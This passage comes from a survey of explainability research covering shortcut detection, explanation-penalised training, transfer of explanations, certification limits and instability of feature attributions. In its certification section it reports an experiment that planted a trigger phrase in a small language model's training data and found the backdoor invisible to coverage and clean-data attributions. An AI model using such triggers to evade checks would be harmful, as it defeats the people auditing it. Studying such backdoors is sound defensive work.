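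They also tested concept activation, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than saliency maps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the faulty and clean models looked alike. A third method ranks the training images that most influenced a prediction. The engineer can find the tag this way only by starting from an image that contains it.

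In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among participants who were not warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made these participants warier but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who were warned, only those who saw concept activation scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

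Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their test with artificial saliency maps, ideal explanations and pure noise scored almost the same on the comparison in the middle row (0.991 and 0.996). They proposed replacing the engineer with a classifier that uses explanations to distinguish faulty networks from clean ones. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each.

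Given a single saliency map, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83 per cent when it was a stripe and 72 per cent when it was noise over the whole image. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Given rankings of training images instead, it was right 89, 88 and 80 per cent of the time. With saliency maps for pictures from the affected class that did not contain the shortcut, it was right 84 to 90 per cent of the time. The maps therefore contained evidence of the shortcut even when the picture did not, though Cardozo and colleagues note that people often could not see this evidence. However, the classifier had learned from many networks with the same shortcut, and an engineer with one unfamiliar model has no such examples.

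### Newer methods of discovery

Later methods look for patterns across a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) observes that most analyses examine one saliency map at a time without statistical tests. It instead divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests whether the rankings differ between models. This suits shortcuts that appear in the same place across images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) handles shortcuts whose position varies by adding up the saliency scores within meaningful regions, such as objects, and reports finding shortcuts that hardly affected accuracy. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to regions of particular training images, which revealed small patches that conventional attribution had missed.

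*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests a method that detects shortcuts by looking for concepts that recur across explanations. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four and raised no false alarms. It described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound.

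*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) presents a method for classifiers that use both images and text. The method measures how much of each prediction comes from the image and how much from the text, then flags cases that differ from a reference population. A planted mark in pictures of digits raised the image's average share from 39.6 to 74.9 per cent. The method flagged every case with an image shortcut and 73.8 per cent of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms. A looser threshold raised the detection rate for text shortcuts to 81.0 per cent, but it also flagged 4.4 to 6.7 per cent of clean cases.

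These results are better than those of Adebayo and colleagues, but the tests are not directly comparable. The researchers again chose the shortcuts themselves, mostly distinct sounds or marks. The method for images and text also depends on its reference population. If most reference cases contained the shortcut, heavy reliance on it would look normal. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that concept-based audits remain less useful when the shortcut is unknown and varies between images.

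### Training with a penalty on explanations

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can use explanations during training to discourage the model from relying on it. In the simplest version, someone outlines the relevant region of each training image, and the loss function penalises saliency outside it. Drawing the outlines takes a lot of work, but Medina and colleagues' method, eX2L, needs only a label for the confounder, the misleading property. For photographs of birds, the label records whether the background is land or water.

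The method trains two networks together. The label classifier identifies the bird, and the confounder classifier identifies the background. At each step, both process the same photograph, and GradCAM produces a heat map for each. GradCAM starts from the feature maps A₁, A₂, … in the network's last convolutional layer, which record where in the image each internal feature is active. It weights each map by αₖ, the average sensitivity of the correct answer's score to that map, adds them up and sets negative values to zero:

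H = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ).

The algorithm rescales each heat map to run from 0 to 1 and minimises

L(bird) + λ₁ · L + λ₂ · S(H_bird, H_background).

The first two terms are the ordinary prediction losses of the two classifiers. S measures how similar the heat maps are, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms. In one version, S is the negative of the average absolute difference between the maps.

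Suppose a photograph has four regions: the bird, two patches of water and the sky. If the background map is (0, 1, 1, 0) and the bird map is (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), the average difference is (0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.25, so S = −0.25. If the label classifier learns to use only the bird, its map becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), the average difference rises to 0.75 and S falls to −0.75. With λ₂ = 1, this lowers the loss by 0.5. The penalty also acts on the confounder classifier, so that network could reduce the overlap by relying on other regions, but its own prediction loss limits this.

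Medina and colleagues compared eX2L with ordinary training and with GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Each cell of the table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The eX2L results are for the version described above.

| Benchmark | Confounder | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | eX2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Colour | 33.0 / 25.1 | 66.1 / 63.8 | 69.0 / 67.6 |
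| Birds | Land or water | 62.9 / 23.7 | 90.5 / 86.0 | 89.6 / 87.5 |
| Hair colour of celebrities | Sex | 95.6 / 39.6 | 91.9 / 84.1 | 90.8 / 82.6 |
| Dog breeds, easy | Background | 91.0 / 84.1 | 95.1 / 90.3 | 94.3 / 88.1 |
| Dog breeds, hard | Background | 77.4 / 54.9 | 77.7 / 54.4 | 82.2 / 66.3 |

Ordinary training does worse than guessing on the digits because the link between colour and answer is reversed in the test. eX2L has higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training on every benchmark, by more than 40 percentage points on three of them. But the comparison is unfair because ordinary training drew its examples at random, while eX2L and GroupDRO drew equally from every combination of label and confounder, which already weakens the shortcut. When Medina and colleagues ran eX2L with random instead of balanced sampling, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86 to 53 per cent on validation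 images of birds and from 66 to 5 per cent on the digits. They did not report ordinary training with balanced sampling, so the contribution of the penalty itself is unknown.

GroupDRO is the fairer comparison, and eX2L performs better than it on three benchmarks and worse on two. The only large difference, 12 points on the hard dog benchmark, is based on three training runs, across which eX2L's result had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. With a newer network, ConvNeXt-Base, the difference on that benchmark was only 3 points. Worst-group accuracy on that benchmark also depended on the choice of similarity measure, ranging from 38 to 66 per cent across five versions of eX2L.

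The penalty also can't separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as a digit's colour and shape, though it can separate a bird from the water behind it. On the celebrity photographs, the two classifiers needed overlapping parts of the head, and Medina and colleagues found that softer similarity measures worked better there. A change in the heat map doesn't prove that the network has stopped using the confounder, so they also measured how much the bird network's internal activity differed between land and water backgrounds. The difference was 20 for eX2L, 128 for GroupDRO and 144 for ordinary training, so the eX2L network had lost much of its information about the background.

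### What each approach must know in advance

| Approach | What its user needs |
|---|---|
| Test on data from elsewhere | Data from a place where the shortcut fails |
| Saliency map | An image that contains the shortcut, and the class that the shortcut indicates |
| Concept activation | The shortcut itself, with example images |
| Ranking of training images | A test image that contains the shortcut |
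| Search for recurring concepts | Someone who can judge whether a concept is a legitimate clue |
| Penalty outside an outlined region | An outline for every training image |
| GroupDRO | A group label for every training image |
| eX2L | A confounder label for every training image |

*ShortcutProbe* (2025) aims to remove the need for group labels. It looks for shortcuts in a trained model and then retrains the model so that relying on them leads to high losses. This helps when nobody has recorded the confounder, but the method must infer which patterns are irrelevant to the task.

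Even with complete labels, these methods cannot work on some datasets. In the Valencian dataset, every positive X-ray came from one collection and every negative X-ray from another. If a developer used the collection as the confounder, eX2L's two classifiers would have the same task, and the penalty would push the label classifier away from diseased lungs as well as from letters and borders. Balanced sampling could not help, because the negative collection has no positive images to draw. DeGrave and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that train a network to ignore the source of its images. They recommend collecting and processing X-rays in a way that matches the patients the system will serve.

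## Transferability of what an explanation says

Researchers use the word transferability for several things that bear on whether a model will still work when, for example, a hospital uses it on new patients. Lipton uses it for the model's performance in a new setting, and notes that people transfer their skills to unfamiliar situations far better than models do. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are more concerned with what the user knows. An explanation may help someone find the limits within which they can reuse a model, or apply what it has learned to another problem. They add that a model may transfer well without being explainable.

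An explanation of a model can also transfer, meaning that it stays accurate on new data. This can happen even when the model itself fails. A bird classifier that relies on the background of photographs will probably still do so with photographs from a new lake, and someone who knows this can predict which birds it will get wrong.

Whether an explanation transfers depends on what it describes. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Pan Li (2026) distinguishes four things an explanation can describe: the fitted model, the observed data, the population behind the data, and the causes at work in that population. Li notes that claims about each need stronger evidence than claims about the one before. The pneumonia project's asthma rule was true of the model and the hospital's records, and it was true of the hospital's patients while the hospital's treatment policy lasted, but it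 was never true as a claim about causes.

An explanation of the model alone may also fit all the familiar data and be wrong elsewhere. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model that must choose a gender when it turns "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine "el". The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it may respond to men, which would be harmless. No sentence in the training data can show which explanation is right, but a sentence about a male nurse could. Lee and colleagues therefore want explanations to make falsifiable predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

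### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran a test of this kind on small networks that accept or reject strings of brackets. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The networks could learn either of two rules:

- *Equal count* accepts a string if o(n) = c(n).
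- *Nested* accepts it if, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The equal count and nested rules both accept `(())` and both reject `()))`. Only equal count accepts `())(`, which has two brackets of each kind but closes one before opening it. The training data contained only strings for which the two rules give the same result, so a network could classify them all correctly using either rule. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 unfamiliar strings like `())(`, all of which equal count accepts and nested rejects.

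They trained 270 transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in width, strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), random starting values and order of the training data. All of them classified at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly, but their results on unfamiliar strings varied widely. Sixty-six networks accepted every unfamiliar string, while 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, and only three of those 28 rejected every one.

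Another 18 networks, each with a single layer, accepted an unfamiliar string if its first bracket was an opening one. They could not have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it classifies only 75 per cent of them correctly. Even a correct account of how these networks classified familiar strings would therefore have been wrong about unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues examined a network's attention heads to predict which rule it would follow. A head assigns a weight to each position in the string and mostly passes on information from the positions with high weights. The researchers looked at the weights at the end of the string, where the network produces its output. They called position j a violation if o(j) < c(j), so the third and fourth positions in the familiar string `()))` are violations. A head with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 separates the violations from the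 other positions by giving them more weight, and a head with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 separates them by giving them less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position in at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both.

No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nested rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject more than half of the unfamiliar strings. However, only 68 per cent of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head.

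The researchers also tried to predict the behaviour of networks they had set aside. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing networks that follow the nested rule from those that do not (guessing gives 0.5). For the right-hand column, the predictor's training data included no network with the same combination of depth and weight decay as the network being tested.

| Information used | Random selection of networks | Unseen combination |
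|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Depth and weight decay largely determine the rule, so someone who has already trained many similar networks can do best without looking inside a new one. For an unseen combination of depth and weight decay, these settings are almost useless, but the internal patterns still carry some information. Part of the drop from 0.85 to 0.73 may come from the one-layer networks, which are easy to rank and appear only in the left-hand column.

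Both internal methods require knowledge that an engineer with one finished model may lack. The researchers used the nested rule to define a hierarchical head, so they had to know which rules were possible. The general statistics, such as the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, do not refer to any rule. But the predictor that used them had to learn from other networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings was known, as the classifier of Cardozo and colleagues did. Li and colleagues also expect single heads to be less informative in larger models.

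They repeated the study with 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front gives the right answer. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", only moving the main one works, and the other rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In 59 networks, an early attention head attended strongly to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. About 76 per cent of these networks favoured the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences. The reported figures imply that about 67 per cent of all 79 networks did so, which makes the result weaker than it looks. Among the 20 networks without such a head, the share was about 40 per cent.

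Lee and colleagues rate four families of interpretability methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. No family meets all three standards, and attention patterns meet none. The bracket study is a counterexample to the rating that attention patterns are not predictive, at least for small networks whose possible rules are known.

### Whether a predictive pattern must cause the behaviour

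A pattern inside a network may predict behaviour without causing it, as in Joshi and colleagues' example of refusals. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every attention head to attend equally to all preceding symbols, which erases any pattern.

The effect depended on the kind of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always give violations more weight. Sign-matching heads do so only when the string has too many closing brackets, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions. Both kinds were more common in networks that followed the nested rule. Erasing attention patterns made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the rule less often, as one would expect if the heads helped to implement it. But it made networks with sign-matching heads follow the rule more often, so those heads had apparently been working against the rule even though their presence predicted it.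 Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are a by-product of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they instead used behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, erasing attention tended to weaken the nested rule for both kinds of head. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. The question-forming networks are a clearer example, because the researchers identified the heads on familiar sentences and disabling them changed the preference for the correct rule by less than one percentage point on average.

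An engineer could use such a pattern to anticipate a failure but could not repair the model by removing it. A head that seems unimportant in a test on familiar data may also matter a great deal on other data. Erasing attention in the bracket networks lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but often had a large effect on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

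Causal tests can still improve predictions. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others, which found that features with a causal role on familiar data predicted a language model's errors in new conditions better than features without one.

### How a rare error in an explanation becomes common

Some explanations, such as surrogate models, make predictions of their own. Pan Li proves that a surrogate which does almost as well as the model on the original data may do much worse after a shift. Assume that the average losses of the two differ by at most ε on the original data, and that in some region A the surrogate's average loss is higher by at least δ. If a share λ of the new data comes from A and the rest from the original mix, then

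surrogate's loss − model's loss ≥ λδ − ε.

Consider a bank whose lending model is always right, and a rule list that matches it for everyone except the self-employed, who make up 1 per cent of applicants. The list is wrong about all of them, so it is wrong in 1 per cent of cases. The bank then opens a branch where 70 per cent of applicants resemble the old ones and the other 30 per cent are all self-employed. The list's error rate becomes

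0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.307,

or 30.7 per cent. With ε = 0.01, δ = 1 and λ = 0.3, the theorem guarantees a difference of at least 29 percentage points.

The list's error rate rises in proportion to the shift. If only 1 per cent of the new data came from the extra group, the error rate would rise to about 2 per cent. The theorem also allows the model itself to get worse. Its average loss can change by up to λ times the largest possible loss, so a model that was less reliable for the self-employed could make up to 30 percentage points more errors at the new branch. Li's plain-language summary, that the shift leaves the model "unchanged", is therefore too strong.

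Simplification also does not always produce a region like A. The theorem requires a region where the explanation is worse on average than the model, but where the two disagree, the model may be wrong.

Li's remedy is to combine many explanations that support about equally accurate predictions. This helps if they err in different places, but the theorem also applies to the combination if it has a region of systematic error. A bank that still has access to its model can also run the model and the rule list on new applications and count how often they disagree, without waiting to see who repays. A saliency map does not allow this check because it makes no predictions.

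### Why good predictions do not certify an explanation

A model can pass its tests for bad reasons, as the orange-basketball classifier did. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that no measure can rule this out if it depends only on a model's inputs, outputs and the correct answers in the test data. Such measures include accuracy, calibration (whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time) and coverage (how often a set of candidate answers contains the correct one).

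Their proof constructs two models that differ in a single input. A minimal version is

score₁ = 2x and score₂ = 2x + 8v,

where v is zero in every test case. The two models give identical outputs on the test data, so every such measure agrees about them. But their sensitivities to x and v are (2, 0) and (2, 8). If the first model serves as the reference, the cosine similarity of the second to it is 2 / √68, or about 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. When v becomes 1 in use, the second model's score jumps by 8 and many of its answers may change. In a simulation with a planted weight of 8, the similarity fell below 0.19 and accuracy in use fell from 82 to 41 per cent, although the two models' test results were the same.

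The input v could be a phrase that an attacker planted or a sensor that gives no signal under normal conditions. v does not have to be exactly constant. In another simulation, it had a standard deviation of up to 0.1 in the test data, and coverage still differed by less than 0.005.

The theorem assumes that testers see only ordinary test data. A tester who tried a single case with v = 1 could tell the models apart from their outputs alone. Shakhovska and colleagues recognise that the theorem does not cover tests on data from the new conditions, so its claim that detection requires access to the model's structure holds only for checks made without such data. The assumption may be realistic, since a tester would have to guess which phrase or sensor to try.

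They also use "fidelity" unusually, to mean closeness to a reference profile. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, (2, 8) describes the second model perfectly. It scores badly because the model differs from the reference. The check therefore detects a changed model, not a false explanation, and it requires a reference that somebody already trusts.

Checking sensitivities reveals the difference between the models in this example because the second model is linear, so it is sensitive to v even where v is zero. If its score were 2x + 8 × max(0, v − 0.5), its sensitivity to v would be zero in every test case, and checking the explanation would not reveal the difference either.

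The researchers saw a similar result in their own experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model they adapted to predict which Telegram messages people forward most. They planted a trigger phrase in a fifth of the training messages from one class. Adding the phrase to other messages then fooled the model 99 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent when the phrase had not been planted in training. Coverage on clean messages stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, so it did not reveal the trigger, and neither did attributions computed on clean messages.

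A linear model of the same task gave more encouraging results. As the attack grew stronger, its success rate rose from 28 to 88 per cent. Accuracy on matching validation data also rose, from 73 to 89 per cent, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have thought the model was improving. The distance between the model's attributions and the reference rose from 0.10 to 0.18, but the researchers withhold their certificate only above 0.20, so even the most heavily compromised model would have passed.

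### Adapting an explanation to new data

The features that a sparse autoencoder learns from a network's activity on one collection of text may not carry over to another. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing harmful requests, found using chat data, that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric account of such failures. A network's activity usually varies mostly along a limited number of directions. The autoencoder's decoder learns to rebuild activity along the directions that matter in its training data, but activity on new text may vary along different ones.

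They measure the mismatch by

Δ = ‖P_new − P_dec‖,

where P_new projects activity onto the network's main directions on the new data, P_dec projects it onto the decoder's main directions, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In two dimensions, with one main direction each, a turn of 30 degrees gives Δ = √2 × sin 30° ≈ 0.71. If the average squared activity is 9 along the new main direction and 1 across it, the best single direction would miss 1 unit, whereas the old one misses 9 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 3. Lim and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of this loss, here 2 units, always lies between two multiples of Δ².

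Their method first rotates the decoder's directions to match those of the new data, then refits them by regression to rebuild the new activity more accurately. The encoder stays the same, so each input activates the same features as strongly as before. Adaptation needs about 2,000 samples of the network's activity on unlabelled text. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it takes half a second, while retraining the explainer takes about 39 minutes.

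Lim and colleagues call Δ the "faithfulness gap", but they measure faithfulness separately, by removing the 32 most important features and recording how much the model's score for its answer falls. They normalise this fall, and a larger value means greater faithfulness. The table shows the results for GPT-2 on prompts designed to induce false statements. The explainer is a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of part of a layer from its input.

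| Version of the explainer | Δ | Effect of removing top features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotation and refit | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Closing the gap completely made the explanation less faithful, so Δ is a poor substitute for measuring faithfulness directly. The full method did better than the original explainer on every kind of new text tested, but the size of the improvement varied widely. On financial filings, the score for a transcoder on Pythia-1.4B rose from 0.83 to 1.65. On the prompts that induce false statements, the score for a sparse autoencoder on the larger Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. Retraining was not a safe alternative, since it lowered GPT-2's score on those prompts from 0.74 to 0.53.

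The method needs data from the new conditions, so a developer cannot use it to predict a failure before the shift occurs. Adapting the decoder may also change what a feature means. Lim and colleagues examined three features that were active on a prompt for which GPT-2 should predict the word "American". With the original decoder, the features together favoured a set of unrelated words over words for nationalities by 0.55 points. With the adapted decoder, they favoured the nationality words by 1.39 points, although their activity had not changed. Anyone who had named these features using the original decoder would have to recheck the names.

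## Reproducibility of models and of their explanations

An explanation can change even when the data stay the same. A lender that analyses the same refusal twice may get two different lists of reasons. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, define reproducibility as getting the same results from rerunning a procedure on the same data. In practice, people repeat an analysis in several ways, and an explanation may stay the same under only some of them.

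| Question | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does rerunning the explanation method give the same result? | Random choices inside the method | Model and case |
| Does retraining the model? | Random choices in training, or the sample of data | Task and training recipe |
| Do different explanation methods agree? | Method | Model and case |
| Does a tiny change to the input alter the explanation? | Input, slightly | Model and method |
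| Can another team repeat the study? | People, computers and perhaps code | Published description |

### Two features with the same information

Suppose a lender records each applicant's monthly income twice, from payslips (x₁) and from a tax return (x₂), both in thousands of dollars. In the training data, the two figures are almost always the same. Three possible models are

A = 2x₁, B = 2x₂ and C = x₁ + x₂.

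An applicant with an income of 5 on both documents gets a score of 10 from each model. Suppose the average income is 3, and we explain each score by multiplying each weight by the difference from the average. The explanation for model A then gives the payslips 4 points and the tax return 0, the one for model B reverses these values, and the one for model C gives each document 2 points. All three explanations are faithful to their models. The models' predictions differ only when the two documents show different incomes. For example, a self-employed applicant with 1 on the payslips and 5 on the tax return gets 2 from model A, 10 from model B and 6 from model C.

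The three models belong to the same Rashomon set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and the statistician Leo Breiman introduced it into modelling in 2001. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define the set as

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε },

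where L(f) is a model's error on held-out data, L* is the lowest error in the family of models, and ε is a tolerance. If the best model is wrong in 8 per cent of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of up to 9 per cent. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, propose a broader definition, in which two models must perform similarly on every measure the developer cares about, such as fairness as well as accuracy.

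*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every feature) all at once. For example, a faithful ranking may put payslips first for model A and tax returns first for model B, but a stable ranking must give both models the same order. Declaring a tie avoids the contradiction but leaves the ranking incomplete. Rankings from a single model can flip up to half the time after retraining, while averages over many models are stable but contain ties. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent showed the instability.

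The lender could also treat the two documents as one feature called "income". That feature's score is 4 under all three models, so this explanation is stable and faithful. But it doesn't show which document the model uses, and the self-employed applicant's score depends on that.

### Rerunning the explanation method

SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. An exact calculation for d features covers 2^(d−1) combinations of the other features for each feature. With 16 features, that is 32,768 combinations per feature, so SHAP methods usually approximate the calculation. They also replace the features left out of a combination with values from a "background" sample of past cases, so a different sample can change the explanation.

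Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a model that confidently refuses someone a loan. One run of SHAP ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three most important features. Another run on the same model and applicant ranked savings, current account status and credit history highest.

To measure how much explanations vary with the background sample, Hwang and colleagues explained the predictions of five types of model on four datasets, using five background samples of 100 cases each, and compared every pair of runs. The feature scores changed little, but the rankings changed more. If two features have scores of 0.031 and 0.030, a change of 0.001 in each, in opposite directions, is enough to swap them. Hwang and colleagues counted how often the top three features differed by more than a reference level, obtained by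 randomly perturbing a ranking. For one type of neural network, this happened in 24 to 30 per cent of comparisons on three of the datasets and in 49 per cent on the fourth, Give Me Some Credit. On that dataset, even the top feature differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons.

The top-ranked feature was much more stable on two smaller datasets, where it stayed first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. A larger background sample can also reduce the noise, but it takes longer to compute. With 100 background cases, explaining 9,000 predictions once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. The model's confidence was a poor indicator of how stable its explanations were, since explanations of very confident predictions could also be unstable.

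Summarising the background data as a small number of typical cases with K-Means greatly reduced the variation in explanations between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those based on the full background by more than the reference level in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent for random samples. Hwang and colleagues don't call this simply an error, because a different background sets a different point of comparison. Still, a lender who wanted to compare applicants with its actual customers would get consistent explanations based on the wrong comparison.

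### Retraining the model

Gan and colleagues studied a larger change, in which the training data vary as well. They split each dataset at random 100 times, retrained the models and compared the resulting lists of important features. One of their measures averages the overlap between two lists at each depth:

overlap = (1/k) Σ |A_d ∩ B_d| / d, for d = 1 to k,

where A_d and B_d are the first d features on each list. For the lists (debt, tenure, age) and (tenure, debt, age), the overlaps are 0, 1 and 1, so the score is about 0.67.

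Stability scores were often low and varied widely between methods. On one genetic dataset, the most stable method scored above 0.9 and all the others below 0.3. That method shuffles one feature's values at a time and measures how much worse a random forest predicts. No method was the most stable on every dataset. Simple models did not always give the most stable explanations, and more accurate methods were not generally more stable. A lender therefore can't infer from high test accuracy or a readable model that the listed reasons would stay the same with a new sample of customers.

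Gan and colleagues also found explanations notably less stable than predictions. Part of this difference may come from how stability is measured. Two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time must agree on at least 80 per cent of cases, whereas two lists of the top ten features out of thousands may have nothing in common.

Apicella and colleagues kept the data fixed and asked which random choices in training matter. They trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in their starting values, only in the order of the training examples, or only in dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. The networks in a fourth pool differed in all three. They used three tabular and two image datasets.

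On the tabular data, changing the starting values had the largest effect. It produced smaller Rashomon sets, meaning that fewer networks came within the tolerance of the best one, but the networks in these sets disagreed more about individual cases and usually also about which features mattered. Changing the order of examples or the dropout produced larger sets whose members were more alike. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore a poor guide to how much its members disagree. The comparison of features included only pairs of networks that gave the same answer, so the differences in explanations cannot be due to different answers.

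The source of randomness made less difference on images. Apicella and colleagues cannot tell whether this is due to the data or to the different type of network they used for images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had nearly equal accuracy, about 86 per cent, but for up to half of the test images, at least two networks in the set disagreed. This measure, called ambiguity, makes disagreement look common because it counts an image even if only one network differs from the rest. If one network out of 100 classifies a photograph differently from the other 99, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs of networks (2 per cent) disagree about it.

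Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of retraining and of rerunning SHAP. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two smaller datasets, while rerunning SHAP caused more on the two larger ones. Developers may therefore gain more from stabilising the model when they have little data, and from stabilising the explanation method when they have plenty.

### Small changes to the input

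An adversarial attack changes a model's answer, but a small change to the input can also alter the explanation and leave the answer as it was. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measure this with an Explanation Reliability Index,

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ),

where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanation after a small change. If nothing moves, the index is 1, and if Δ is 0.25, it is 0.8. They also apply the index to updates of the model, gradual shifts in the data and duplicated features. Recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, should not change which factor an explanation identifies as important.

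Integrated gradients adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. Its index was 0.99 when the researchers added noise to photographs but only 0.50 when they added noise to recordings of brain activity. Such figures are hard to compare across models because Δ is a plain distance, which depends on the units of the scores. For example, if a lender expresses risk as a fraction, a Δ of 0.02 gives an index of 0.98, but in percentage points the same Δ is 2 and the index is 0.33.

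Some of the results also raise doubts about the benchmark. One reported Δ is −0.29, although a distance cannot be negative. In the test of stability over time on the brain recordings, random scores had an index of 0.996 and integrated gradients had 0.977, so by this measure random noise was the more reliable explanation.

### Whether a stable explanation is a correct one

An explanation method that gives every input the same scores has a perfect stability index of 1. Sengupta and colleagues tested the usefulness of such a method by training a linear model on the features it ranked highest. The model had an R² of about zero, so it explained almost none of the variation in the outcome. A gradient-based method had an index of only 0.21 for stability over time, but a linear model trained on its top features had an R² of 0.87.

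The philosophers Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore require a method to respond to real differences as well as ignore trivial ones. Let z be an input together with the model's output, and E(z) its explanation. Their two conditions are

- if z and z′ are less than ε apart, E(z) and E(z′) must be less than δ apart;
- if z and z′ are more than ε′ apart, E(z) and E(z′) must be more than δ′ apart.

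The method with constant scores meets the first condition but fails the second, as do saliency maps that look the same for a trained network and a randomised one. The output is part of z because two nearly identical photographs may get different labels, for example in an adversarial attack, and their explanations should then differ. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the second condition, since two very different applicants may be refused for the same reason, such as their debts.

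Once each explanation method has passed its own tests, researchers can check whether several methods agree. Gan and colleagues found that different methods often produced different lists of important features from the same data. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because one method may describe the model and another the data. Schuster and Boge therefore compare only methods with the same goal. Agreement is good evidence if the methods have different weaknesses, but methods with a common fault may agree on a wrong answer. For example, two saliency methods that act as edge detectors would highlight the outline of a bird whatever the network had learned. Schuster and Boge regard their criteria as necessary for trust in an explanation, but not as proof that it is correct.

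Stability can be too strict even as a necessary condition. Schuster and Boge also want similar models to receive similar explanations, and suggest that comparing the models' outputs will usually show how similar they are. By that standard, the lender's models A and B are almost identical on the training data, yet a faithful method must attribute one model's output to payslips and the other's to tax returns. A method that gave each document 2 points in both models would pass the test but describe both models wrongly. Schuster and Boge add that comparing models may sometimes require considering their structure, which would distinguish A from B.

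The disagreement between A and B correctly shows that the data do not determine which document matters, so the lender has a reason to examine applicants whose documents differ before choosing a model. But unstable explanations are evidence of such ambiguity only if the explanation method itself is stable, so the lender should first rerun it on a single model. If the explanations change between those runs, averaging several runs will reduce the noise. If they change only after retraining, an average describes the set of models and may not fit the one in use. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing any such average with a measure of how much the models differ.

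### Features that recur across sparse autoencoders

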